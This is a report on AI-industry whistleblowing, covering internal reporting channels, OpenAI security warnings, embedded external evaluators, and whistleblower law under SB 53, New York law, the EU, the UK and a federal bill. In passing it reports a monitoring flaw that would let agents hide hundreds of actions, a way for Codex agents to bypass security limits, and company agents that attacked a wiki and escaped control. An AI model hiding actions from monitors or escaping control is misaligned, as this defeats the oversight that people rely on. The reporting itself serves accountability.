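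Most companies have plenty of problems, so the number of internal reports probably reflects mainly how willing staff are to raise them, rather than how much misconduct there is. Managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before a regulator or a customer's lawyer finds it.

But the study cannot show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A company whose managers listen to staff will probably receive more reports and break fewer laws, and it might do as well without a hotline. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of the dangers that worry AI researchers, many of which arise from legal conduct and have not yet hurt anyone.

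The finding suggests that AI companies should publish the number of reports they receive, and that a very low number would be a bad sign. Anthropic once gave METR some information about how much staff used its reporting channel, for a review of Anthropic's safety framework, but no frontier AI company regularly publishes such figures. In a study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54% did so.

A reporting channel that works well for the company can still be risky for the person who uses it. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. Three-quarters of SEC award winners had also reported internally first. If the same share holds for all SEC whistleblowers, those who start inside the company are about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who go straight to the agency. This is a rough estimate, because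 award winners may not be typical. The gap is unsurprising, since an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about.

### Warnings about security at OpenAI

Reuters first reported in November 2026 that OpenAI staff had warned managers and the board about weak security, citing five people familiar with the matter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) dates the report to 3 November, and NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reproduces it.

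They said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their work. Three of them said the company had not regularly checked its internal tools for security flaws, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Three people also confirmed that Leopold Aschenbrenner had written his memo about Chinese spying.

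Some of these fears proved justified. In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared code store. The attack on Hugging Face came the same month. In August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

OpenAI replied that it was one of the world's most targeted organisations and invested heavily in security. It said it now reviewed its internal tools regularly and that the shared store did not contain model weights. Its spokeswoman did not address whether managers had ignored the warnings. On 2 November, after Reuters asked for comment, the company announced another round of security work.

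These warnings should have been easy for managers to accept, because better security protects OpenAI's own secrets. If managers still put speed first, they would probably be even less likely to act on a warning about a danger only to people outside the company.

The New York Times investigation *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed executives to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further precautions.

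The New York Times saw the messages, so this account does not rely on memory alone. A spokesman told the paper that OpenAI took concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but he recognised "a need to move faster" on security. Using those channels might not have helped the two employees, because Compliance could have found that the executives responsible knew about the risk and had made their decision.

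In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked a German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed only after the story appeared. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said they had known about the attack for weeks but that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the denial did not cover executives.

### Evaluators inside the companies

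Outside evaluators who work within a company can also make its problems public. They can read records that no employee has dared to share, and employees can talk to them without breaking a confidentiality agreement if the company authorises the conversation.

Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the computers it lent them never left the building. An employee might hesitate to mention a skipped test in those conditions.

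The two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security limits. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their full report was 61 pages long, but the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The researchers could not independently reveal what it removed, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Wall Street Journal reported that METR did say OpenAI had redacted some findings. METR presumably had the company's permission to say so. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors that continue this work on new terms.

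Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explained that the company could not make all its safety information public because some would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report.

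Under these terms, Anthropic cannot block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

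METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major test of METR's access, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a much broader right than the one in its October terms. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the aim was to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers.

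METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what the missing evidence means. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently if they had been able to see it.

METR's independence matters more when nobody can check its work. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but it chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for its assessments, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties. A consultant who wants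 to keep a large client has some of the same reasons for caution as an employee with unvested shares.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who study the same risks, except for information about model architectures. The dismissed OpenAI researchers feared that a new design would make a model's reasoning unreadable. An Anthropic researcher with the same fear could not describe the design to METR.

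## What current law protects, and how retaliation is proved

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI, so an employee who is dismissed for taking a concern outside her company has to rely on laws that protect investors or on the laws of the state where she works. Her protection depends on what she reported, whom she told, where she works and, in California, what her job is.

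### Federal law and investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud, certain other frauds, or a breach of SEC rules. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, their supervisor, or a colleague who has the authority to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. If she wins, she can get her job back, along with lost pay, interest and legal costs. She does not have to use private arbitration, even if she agreed to it before the dispute.

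The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the SEC's whistleblower awards, offers double back pay and also covers private companies. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the act protects only people who had reported to the SEC before the retaliation, so telling a manager is not enough.

Sarbanes-Oxley has protected Anthropic's staff since the company listed in November 2026. It already covered staff at Alphabet and Meta, and has covered SpaceX's since June. An Anthropic engineer who reasonably believes that the company has misled shareholders about its safety tests would be protected if she told her manager. An OpenAI engineer with the same concern would have to go to the SEC to get federal protection, because OpenAI has not listed.

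She would still have to explain why the tests mattered to investors, and a company that tells investors nothing about a test has misled them only if that silence makes something else it said misleading. The prospect of an award has also weakened. According to Debevoise, the SEC awarded whistleblowers only $60 million in its 2025 financial year, a steep decline that may partly reflect closer scrutiny of claims.

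### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers almost every employee in the state. It protects someone who has reasonable cause to believe that her employer is breaking a federal or state law or a local, state or federal rule. She can tell a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem.

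The protection applies even if reporting is part of an employee's job. A company therefore can't defend itself by saying that a safety researcher was only doing her work, an argument that worries Ganz and Koch. The protection also applies if the employer punishes her because it wrongly believes she has reported something, or thinks she might.

SB 53, the frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, added many violations that employees can report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that any employee can now report that her company missed the deadline for disclosing a serious incident, misled the public about catastrophic risk, or broke its own published safety framework. Her job title doesn't matter, because each of these is a breach of state law.

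But this gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Bullock and Arnold (April 2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, warned against protecting reports of danger only when a company had violated its own policies, since companies would then avoid adopting strong ones. SB 53 doesn't go that far, but it protects most engineers' reports of danger only if they can connect the danger to a broken rule. A framework that promises ten named tests gives them more to report than one that promises "appropriate testing".

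An employee who wins can recover damages and lawyers' fees, and the employer may also have to pay a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. The engineer in the earlier example lost $2.1 million in unvested shares, so the penalty would hardly matter to her or the company. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code also entitles employees to reinstatement and to lost wages and benefits. It is unsettled whether those benefits include unvested shares.

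### What SB 53 added

SB 53 also protects some reports of danger even when no law has been broken. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits this protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a company loses control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

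The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. A broad reading could include anyone who helps keep the model weights secure. A narrow one might include only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer who wants to report a danger can't be sure which reading a judge would choose.

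The danger also has to be catastrophic. Under SB 53, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct such as murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
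- a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

These limits leave out some serious harms. If a chatbot encouraged 200 vulnerable users to kill themselves over a year, their deaths would probably not count as a single incident. If a criminal uses a model to shut down every hospital in a city, a human is directing the attack, so it doesn't fit the second category. The rule on catastrophic risk wouldn't cover a report of either danger, though a covered employee could still report it if the company had broken a law.

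Under California's new AI law, a covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. The law does not protect her if she goes to a journalist, even when the danger is imminent. Luskin (2025) notes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

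Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who made a report every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report. OpenAI's published policy is less specific about what happens after someone raises a safety concern, so the statute gives covered employees some assurances that the policy does not.

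An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs "reasonable cause" for protection from retaliation. If she reports an honest hunch and her manager identifies her and retaliates, she may have no legal claim. The law does not forbid companies from trying to identify her, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that this is easier if only a few employees can use the channel.

Lawyers disagree about what an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover. SB 53 expressly allows a court to award lawyers' fees and to order a company to stop retaliating. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises employers, interprets the law as also allowing damages for any harm suffered. Luskin criticizes the law for not specifying back pay or damages and for permitting arbitration agreements.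 SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so an employee might also bring California's common-law claim for a dismissal that violates public policy.

A court order at the start of the case may be the most useful remedy. A covered employee can ask for one by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee whose shares vest in three months, for example, could ask to keep her job until the case ends, rather than hope that a court restores the shares years later.

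The law does much less to ensure that anyone acts on an employee's warning, so she may keep her job while the company releases the model on schedule. The Attorney General can sue a company that has broken the law, but has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that is legal. He may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and security.

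### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press investigation, reports that New York will rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI employees. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, an unofficial summary of the amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, lists whistleblower protections among the act's contents but gives no details.

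Section 740 of New York's existing Labor Law protects whistleblowers better than SB 53 in some ways. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" as well as reports of law-breaking, and an employee needs only a reasonable belief that she is right. It sets no minimum number of deaths, is not limited to particular jobs, and also protects former employees and independent contractors. An employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. She can win reinstatement, lost pay and, for the worst conduct, punitive damages.

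Ziosi (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, says that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, where the bill is SB 315. Illinois's general whistleblower law also covers a good-faith report that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". But most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the law is narrower.

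State laws may also face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws. A successful challenge to SB 53 could remove its protection for covered employees, but section 1102.5 would be a much less likely target because it applies to every industry.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, former staff and people who work for a company's suppliers, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers can use an internal channel or go straight to a public authority. They can also go to the press if the authority has failed to act in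 time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger.

The directive applies to breaches, but the AI Act makes it a breach to ignore many dangers. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious threats to public health and safety. An engineer in Dublin who thinks her company has ignored such a risk can therefore argue that it broke the act, even if no rule mentions the particular danger.

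The companies that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information they reasonably believe about systemic risks from the companies' models. According to Kodama and Chen, the companies must remind workers of their whistleblower policy each year. The promise covers outside evaluators as well as employees, but a worker may not be able to enforce it in court herself. The European AI Office, which supervises these companies, has an online tool through which insiders can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. An engineer in San Francisco can use it too, but the directive will probably not protect her job, because her employment contract falls under American law.

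British law is simpler. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that a report is in the public interest and shows, among other things, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety. A Google DeepMind researcher in London can therefore report a dangerous model to her employer without identifying a broken rule. Reporting to an official body is harder, because the government lists which regulators can receive reports on which subjects, and none seems to be responsible for frontier AI as such. Compensation for dismissal over a protected report has no upper limit.

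| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of listed companies, and some contractors' staff | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, back pay, costs |
| Dodd-Frank | People who have reported to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, costs |
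| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of US federal, state or local law | Government, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages, fees, penalty up to $10,000 |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, and breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Court orders, fees; damages disputed |
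| New York, section 740 | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific danger | Managers and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU directive | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | National courts decide |
| UK | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Employer, listed regulators, sometimes others | Uncapped compensation |

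### Proving retaliation

Companies rarely admit to dismissing someone for making a report. They usually give another reason, such as poor work, a reorganisation or a broken rule, and a court has to decide how much that reason mattered. The test is much the same under Section 1102.5, SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley.

1. The employee shows that she made a protected disclosure: a report on a subject the law covers, to a person the law lists, with the necessary belief that it was true.
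2. She shows that the company took adverse action against her. Dismissal clearly counts. A smaller share grant or a bad review may count too, but she has to show that it harmed her.
3. She shows that the report was a "contributing factor" in that action, which means that it played some part. It need not have been the main reason. She has to prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not.
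4. The company can still win if it proves that it would have taken the same action anyway, for legitimate reasons. But it must do so by "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a much higher standard.

Suppose a tester reports a catastrophic danger in May, misses three deadlines in June and is dismissed in July. Her manager had complained about the report in an email, so the judge finds that the report contributed to her dismissal. The judge also thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her for the deadlines alone. That would be enough for the company to win under a preponderance standard, but it loses because it needs clear and convincing evidence. Lawyers sometimes put that higher standard at around 75%, but the statutes give no figure.

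The third step is therefore usually the hardest for the employee, who has to prove it from records that the company holds. Useful evidence includes the time between the report and the dismissal, whether the people who dismissed her knew about the report, whether the company's explanation changed, and how it treated others who broke the same rule. She does not have to show that anyone wanted revenge, as the US Supreme Court confirmed for Sarbanes-Oxley in 2024. In 2022 the California Supreme Court ruled that employees relying on section 1102.5 need not first disprove the employer's stated reason.

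California makes the third step easier when the dismissal comes quickly. Since January 2024, section 98.6 has presumed retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer shows otherwise. An employee who reports on 1 March and loses her job on 20 May, 80 days later, benefits from the presumption. If the company waits until 10 June, she has to prove the link herself. A manager can therefore avoid the presumption by waiting, and a company that decides share grants once a year can avoid it unintentionally.

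The presumption covers reports of law-breaking under section 1102.5, because section 98.6 refers to the chapter that contains section 1102.5. SB 53 put its protections in a new chapter, which section 98.6 does not mention. A safety researcher who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law therefore probably doesn't get the presumption, unless a court decides that legislators meant to include her.

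Other laws divide the burden of proof differently. In the EU, once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had another justification. New York has no contributing-factor rule, and an employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds. New York protects more kinds of report than California does, but an employee there may find it harder to prove her case.

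### The OpenAI dismissals

When these steps are applied to Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, much depends on facts that neither side has published.

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so Sarbanes-Oxley would probably not help the researchers. They are likely to be covered employees under SB 53 because they work on safety, but each would need to have made a protected report. Balesni has the clearest candidate for one, since he says he took his proposal on readable reasoning to a board member and a senior executive. He would have to show that he described a specific and substantial danger, such as people losing control of a model they could no longer monitor. A proposal about good research practice might not be enough. The Hugging Face attack would help his case, because OpenAI's own agents had recently escaped its control.

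Korbak's internal complaint about METR's access might be a report of law-breaking if OpenAI's safety framework had promised outside evaluators more access than the company gave them. The law does not protect public criticism, and Wang's known criticism was public, so she would need to point to something she had told a manager. Korbak's and Balesni's messages to METR and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research would not count either, because neither organization is a government body and California's list of recipients for protected reports contains no outside evaluators.

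The dismissals are plainly adverse actions, so the next question is why OpenAI chose these three people. Balesni had written his proposal by August. If he gave it to the executive after about 3 July, his dismissal would fall within the 90-day window. But the presumption would help him only if he had also reported a breach of the law. Otherwise he would have to show that his report contributed to his dismissal, for example by proving that the people who dismissed him had read it and objected to it.

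OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed all three anyway. It could point to its policy against unapproved communication channels, the deleted messages, Wang's access to an executive's email and the leak to The Information. A company may dismiss an employee for leaking a secret design to the press, because the laws that protect reports to government do not cover such leaks. But the three deny leaking confidential information, and suspicion alone may not meet the standard of proof.

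The most important missing fact is the nature of the breach of trust that OpenAI says it found. A court would also want the dates and wording of the researchers' internal reports, the names of the people who made the decision and what they knew, and records of how OpenAI treated other staff who had used Signal for work.

An arbitration clause in the researchers' employment contracts could keep the whole dispute private. If they asked for a court order, they could cite Korbak's claim that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns, because SB 53 requires the judge to consider that effect.

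### Three insiders and a danger that breaks no law

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco is about to release a model. It has run every test in its safety framework and reported the results honestly. Three people come to believe that the tests miss a danger, because the model gives expert help with a chemical weapon when a user spreads the request over several conversations. No law requires the company to test for this. All three report their concern to California's Attorney General, and each is punished for doing so.

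The first is a safety researcher who tests models for weapons risks. She is a covered employee under SB 53, chemical weapons are among the risks the law lists, and an attack could easily kill more than 50 people. She has to show that she had reasonable cause for her belief, and her test records should help her do that. If the company dismisses her, she can quickly seek a court order and require the company to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

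The second is an engineer who maintains the billing system and noticed the conversations while investigating a customer's complaint. Her evidence may be as good as the researcher's, but she is probably not a covered employee. Section 1102.5 doesn't help her, because she can't name a law the company has broken. A violation of the EU's AI Act would not count, since the section covers only American law.

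Her position might improve if she told her manager first. If the company then kept claiming publicly that its model could not help with chemical weapons, she could report the claim as a false statement about catastrophic risk, which does break the law. She could also give her evidence to the safety researcher, who would be protected in reporting it. But the engineer would depend on a colleague's courage, and the company might still trace the evidence to her.

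The third is an evaluator whose non-profit the company has hired to test the model. After she reports, the company cancels the contract. The Labor Code protects employees, so she has no claim against the company under SB 53 or section 1102.5, even though she may know more about the danger than anyone who works there. Her non-profit could also dismiss her to keep its other clients. She is its employee, but section 1102.5 would not protect her because she has not reported a breach of the law, and SB 53 would not because her employer is not a frontier developer.

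Some people whom companies call contractors may qualify for protection as employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to make sure their contractors also adopt compliant practices, because California defines employment broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers.

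| Where the insider works | Safety researcher | Engineer on another team | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Protected | Probably not protected | Not protected |
| New York | Protected | Protected | Protected if she is an independent contractor; less clear if she works for a non-profit |
| EU | Protected if she reasonably believes the AI Act was breached | The same | The same |
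| UK | Protected for a report to her employer | The same | Mainly protected against her own employer |

Federal law would protect none of them, because none has reported anything about investors. If the company had told shareholders that its model could not help with weapons, all three could have a claim under Dodd-Frank after going to the SEC. If the company were listed, the evaluator might also have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, which the Supreme Court has extended to some employees of listed companies' contractors. Lower courts have disagreed about how far that extension goes.

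### How California's protection became narrower

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected all three insiders. According to Winshell, those drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Legislators changed the text between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to answer opponents. It adds that some supporters might not have had time to reconsider their positions.

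SB 53 was also weaker than the advice behind it. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties. Winshell found that aviation, motor vehicle and railway laws protect more workers and more kinds of report than SB 53 does. A railway worker, for example, can report a hazardous condition in good faith without showing that it might kill 50 people.

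The trade groups CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted the section to be narrower still. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they argued that existing law was enough and that one industry should not have its own rules. They objected that "danger" is too subjective a test because researchers often disagree about what is risky. That is a fair point about AI research, but the word "reasonable" is meant to address it, and New York has its courts apply a similar test to every industry. The groups also wrongly claimed that Sarbanes-Oxley already protects reports of dangers to public health, when it covers fraud and breaches of securities rules.

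Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, gave Winshell a better defence of the narrowing. He argued that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protection unfairly against the companies, which were worried about their trade secrets. This explains why the law doesn't protect disclosures to the press, but not why it leaves out the billing engineer, because she would be reporting to the Attorney General, who must consider trade secrets before sharing a report. California also exempts these reports from its public records law.

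The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of the late changes. He called the law a bold new step because it protects reports of practices that may be legal. That protection is new for most private employees in California, but Illinois and New York already had it, as did the federal government for its own employees.

Winshell's criticism of SB 53 goes too far in two places. Any employee can report a breach of the law before anyone is hurt. Winshell writes that employees have protection only if a problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe, but he relies on the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly determines who is a covered employee. Under another clause, a fall in the value of equity doesn't count as property damage. Winshell reads this as preventing whistleblowers from recovering their losses, but its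 main effect is that a stock-market crash cannot turn a minor accident into a billion-dollar catastrophe. A late change helped employees by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe, which an earlier draft had set at more than 100 deaths, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*.

### Evidence of use

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and no court appears to have published a decision on its whistleblower section. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year on the disclosures he receives, so the first official figures should come soon. They will be anonymous totals, and he must leave out anything that could identify who made a report or reveal a trade secret. If only two or three people have come forward, he may be able to publish little more than the number.

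The number will also be hard to interpret. A low figure might mean that the companies are handling concerns well, that few employees know about the law, or that the billing engineer and the evaluator have taken legal advice and kept quiet. Companies have to tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or a yearly written reminder, but they don't have to tell the public how many employees they consider covered. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many people could have made a report.

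## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and other proposals

California law probably does not protect a billing engineer who tells the authorities that her company's model is dangerous but legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would protect her, because it covers staff in any job and some dangers that break no law. It would give much less protection to an outside evaluator who reported the same problem.

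Chuck Grassley, the Republican senator who wrote to Altman about OpenAI's exit agreements, introduced the bill in the Senate as S.1792 on 15 May 2025. Two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, joined him. House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, the same day. AIP's science-policy page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists one Republican and six Democratic co-sponsors for the House bill.

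### Whom and what the bill covers

US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, so it would apply to a hospital that uses a diagnostic model as well as to OpenAI. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) presents the bill more narrowly, as a law for the staff of AI companies.

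The bill lets people report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or above the state of the art. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

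The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not require a danger to threaten a minimum number of lives. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, published while California's SB 53 was still a bill, describes a hypothetical model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. SB 53 would probably not protect someone who reported that danger, because conventional explosives are not among the risks it lists. The federal bill would protect them, provided the company had failed to deal with the danger.

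A whistleblower is protected even if she is wrong, as long as she reasonably believes that she is reporting one of these problems. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that good faith is enough, but the bill's text is stricter and would not protect someone who reports a sincere but baseless suspicion.

A whistleblower may report to the US attorney general, a regulator or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she may tell her supervisor or anyone "working for the employer" whom she reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem. At companies with unusual governance, it could be unclear whom that phrase covers. Anthropic's trustees do not obviously work for Anthropic, so an employee who took evidence to them might have no protection. A court might also have to decide whether an outside director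 works for the company.

The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, illustrates the bill's scope. His memo warning that foreign spies could steal OpenAI's secrets fits the bill's definition of a security vulnerability almost exactly. He sent it to board members, who could at least have ordered an investigation. But the bill would not have protected him for sharing the planning document with outside researchers.

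The ban on retaliation covers threats, demotion and blacklisting as well as dismissal. It also covers the terms of "post-employment", which would probably stop a company from punishing a former employee by excluding her from a tender offer.

### From a complaint to a jury

Under the bill, an employee who thinks her employer has retaliated against her must first complain to the Department of Labor. The bill borrows its procedure, including the contributing-factor test that Sarbanes-Oxley also uses, from a federal law that protects airline workers. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

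According to Legal 500, the bill gives whistleblowers six years to file a claim, but this period applies only to the lawsuit. The airline law allows 90 days for the first complaint, and the bill sets no other limit for that step. An employee who waited a year for the company to change its mind could therefore lose her claim.

The period for suing is also unclear. An employee may not sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after she learned the relevant facts. Gitau and colleagues take this to mean whichever date comes later, though it could literally mean that either date ends the claim. Their reading is probably right, because the bill also sets an absolute limit of ten years, which would have no effect if every claim ended within six.

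An employee who wins gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The department or the court can add any other remedy it thinks appropriate. A contract cannot waive these rights, and an employer cannot require her to go through arbitration first. If the bill had been law in 2024, the general release in OpenAI's exit papers could not have waived a departing employee's claim under the bill.

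### Two years in Congress

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Encode AI and Public Knowledge, wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in 2025 to support it. According to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, the groups argued that employees had been among the first to warn about AI's risks, often when the conduct was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement from the Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2025) that staff have first-hand knowledge of practices that may endanger national security.

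In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The bill did not pass, and Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November.

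Congress had not finished the defence bill by the beginning of December. The loudest argument about it was over sales of AI chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither version of the proposal becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The next Congress may be more receptive to the bill. Democrats won both chambers in November, and three of the bill's six Senate sponsors are Democrats. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has just won a House seat, includes AI whistleblower protections in his plans, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm cautions that divided government makes the timing of any AI law uncertain.

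The bill seems to have no organised public opposition. LawAI observes that whistleblower protection has been less controversial than other AI rules, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. But the trade groups that opposed SB 53's whistleblower section complained that "danger" was too subjective a test, and the federal bill relies on the same term.

### What double back pay would cover

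The bill doesn't say whether back pay includes shares. This matters a great deal to an engineer who earns $560,000 a year, half of it in shares. If her company dismissed her for a protected report and she was out of work for two years before she won, her lost pay would be $1.12 million with shares included and $560,000 without them, assuming the value of the shares stayed constant.

| What counts as pay | Lost pay per year | Lost pay over two years | Award after doubling |
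|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | $280,000 | $560,000 | $1.12 million |
| Salary, and shares at the grant price | $560,000 | $1.12 million | $2.24 million |
| Salary, and shares at three times the grant price | $1.12 million | $2.24 million | $4.48 million |

An award on salary alone happens to replace exactly what she lost if the share price has not moved, but only half if the price has tripled. Gitau and colleagues describe remedies that cover 20% to 30% of the harm, which could happen to someone with a larger proportion of her pay in shares.

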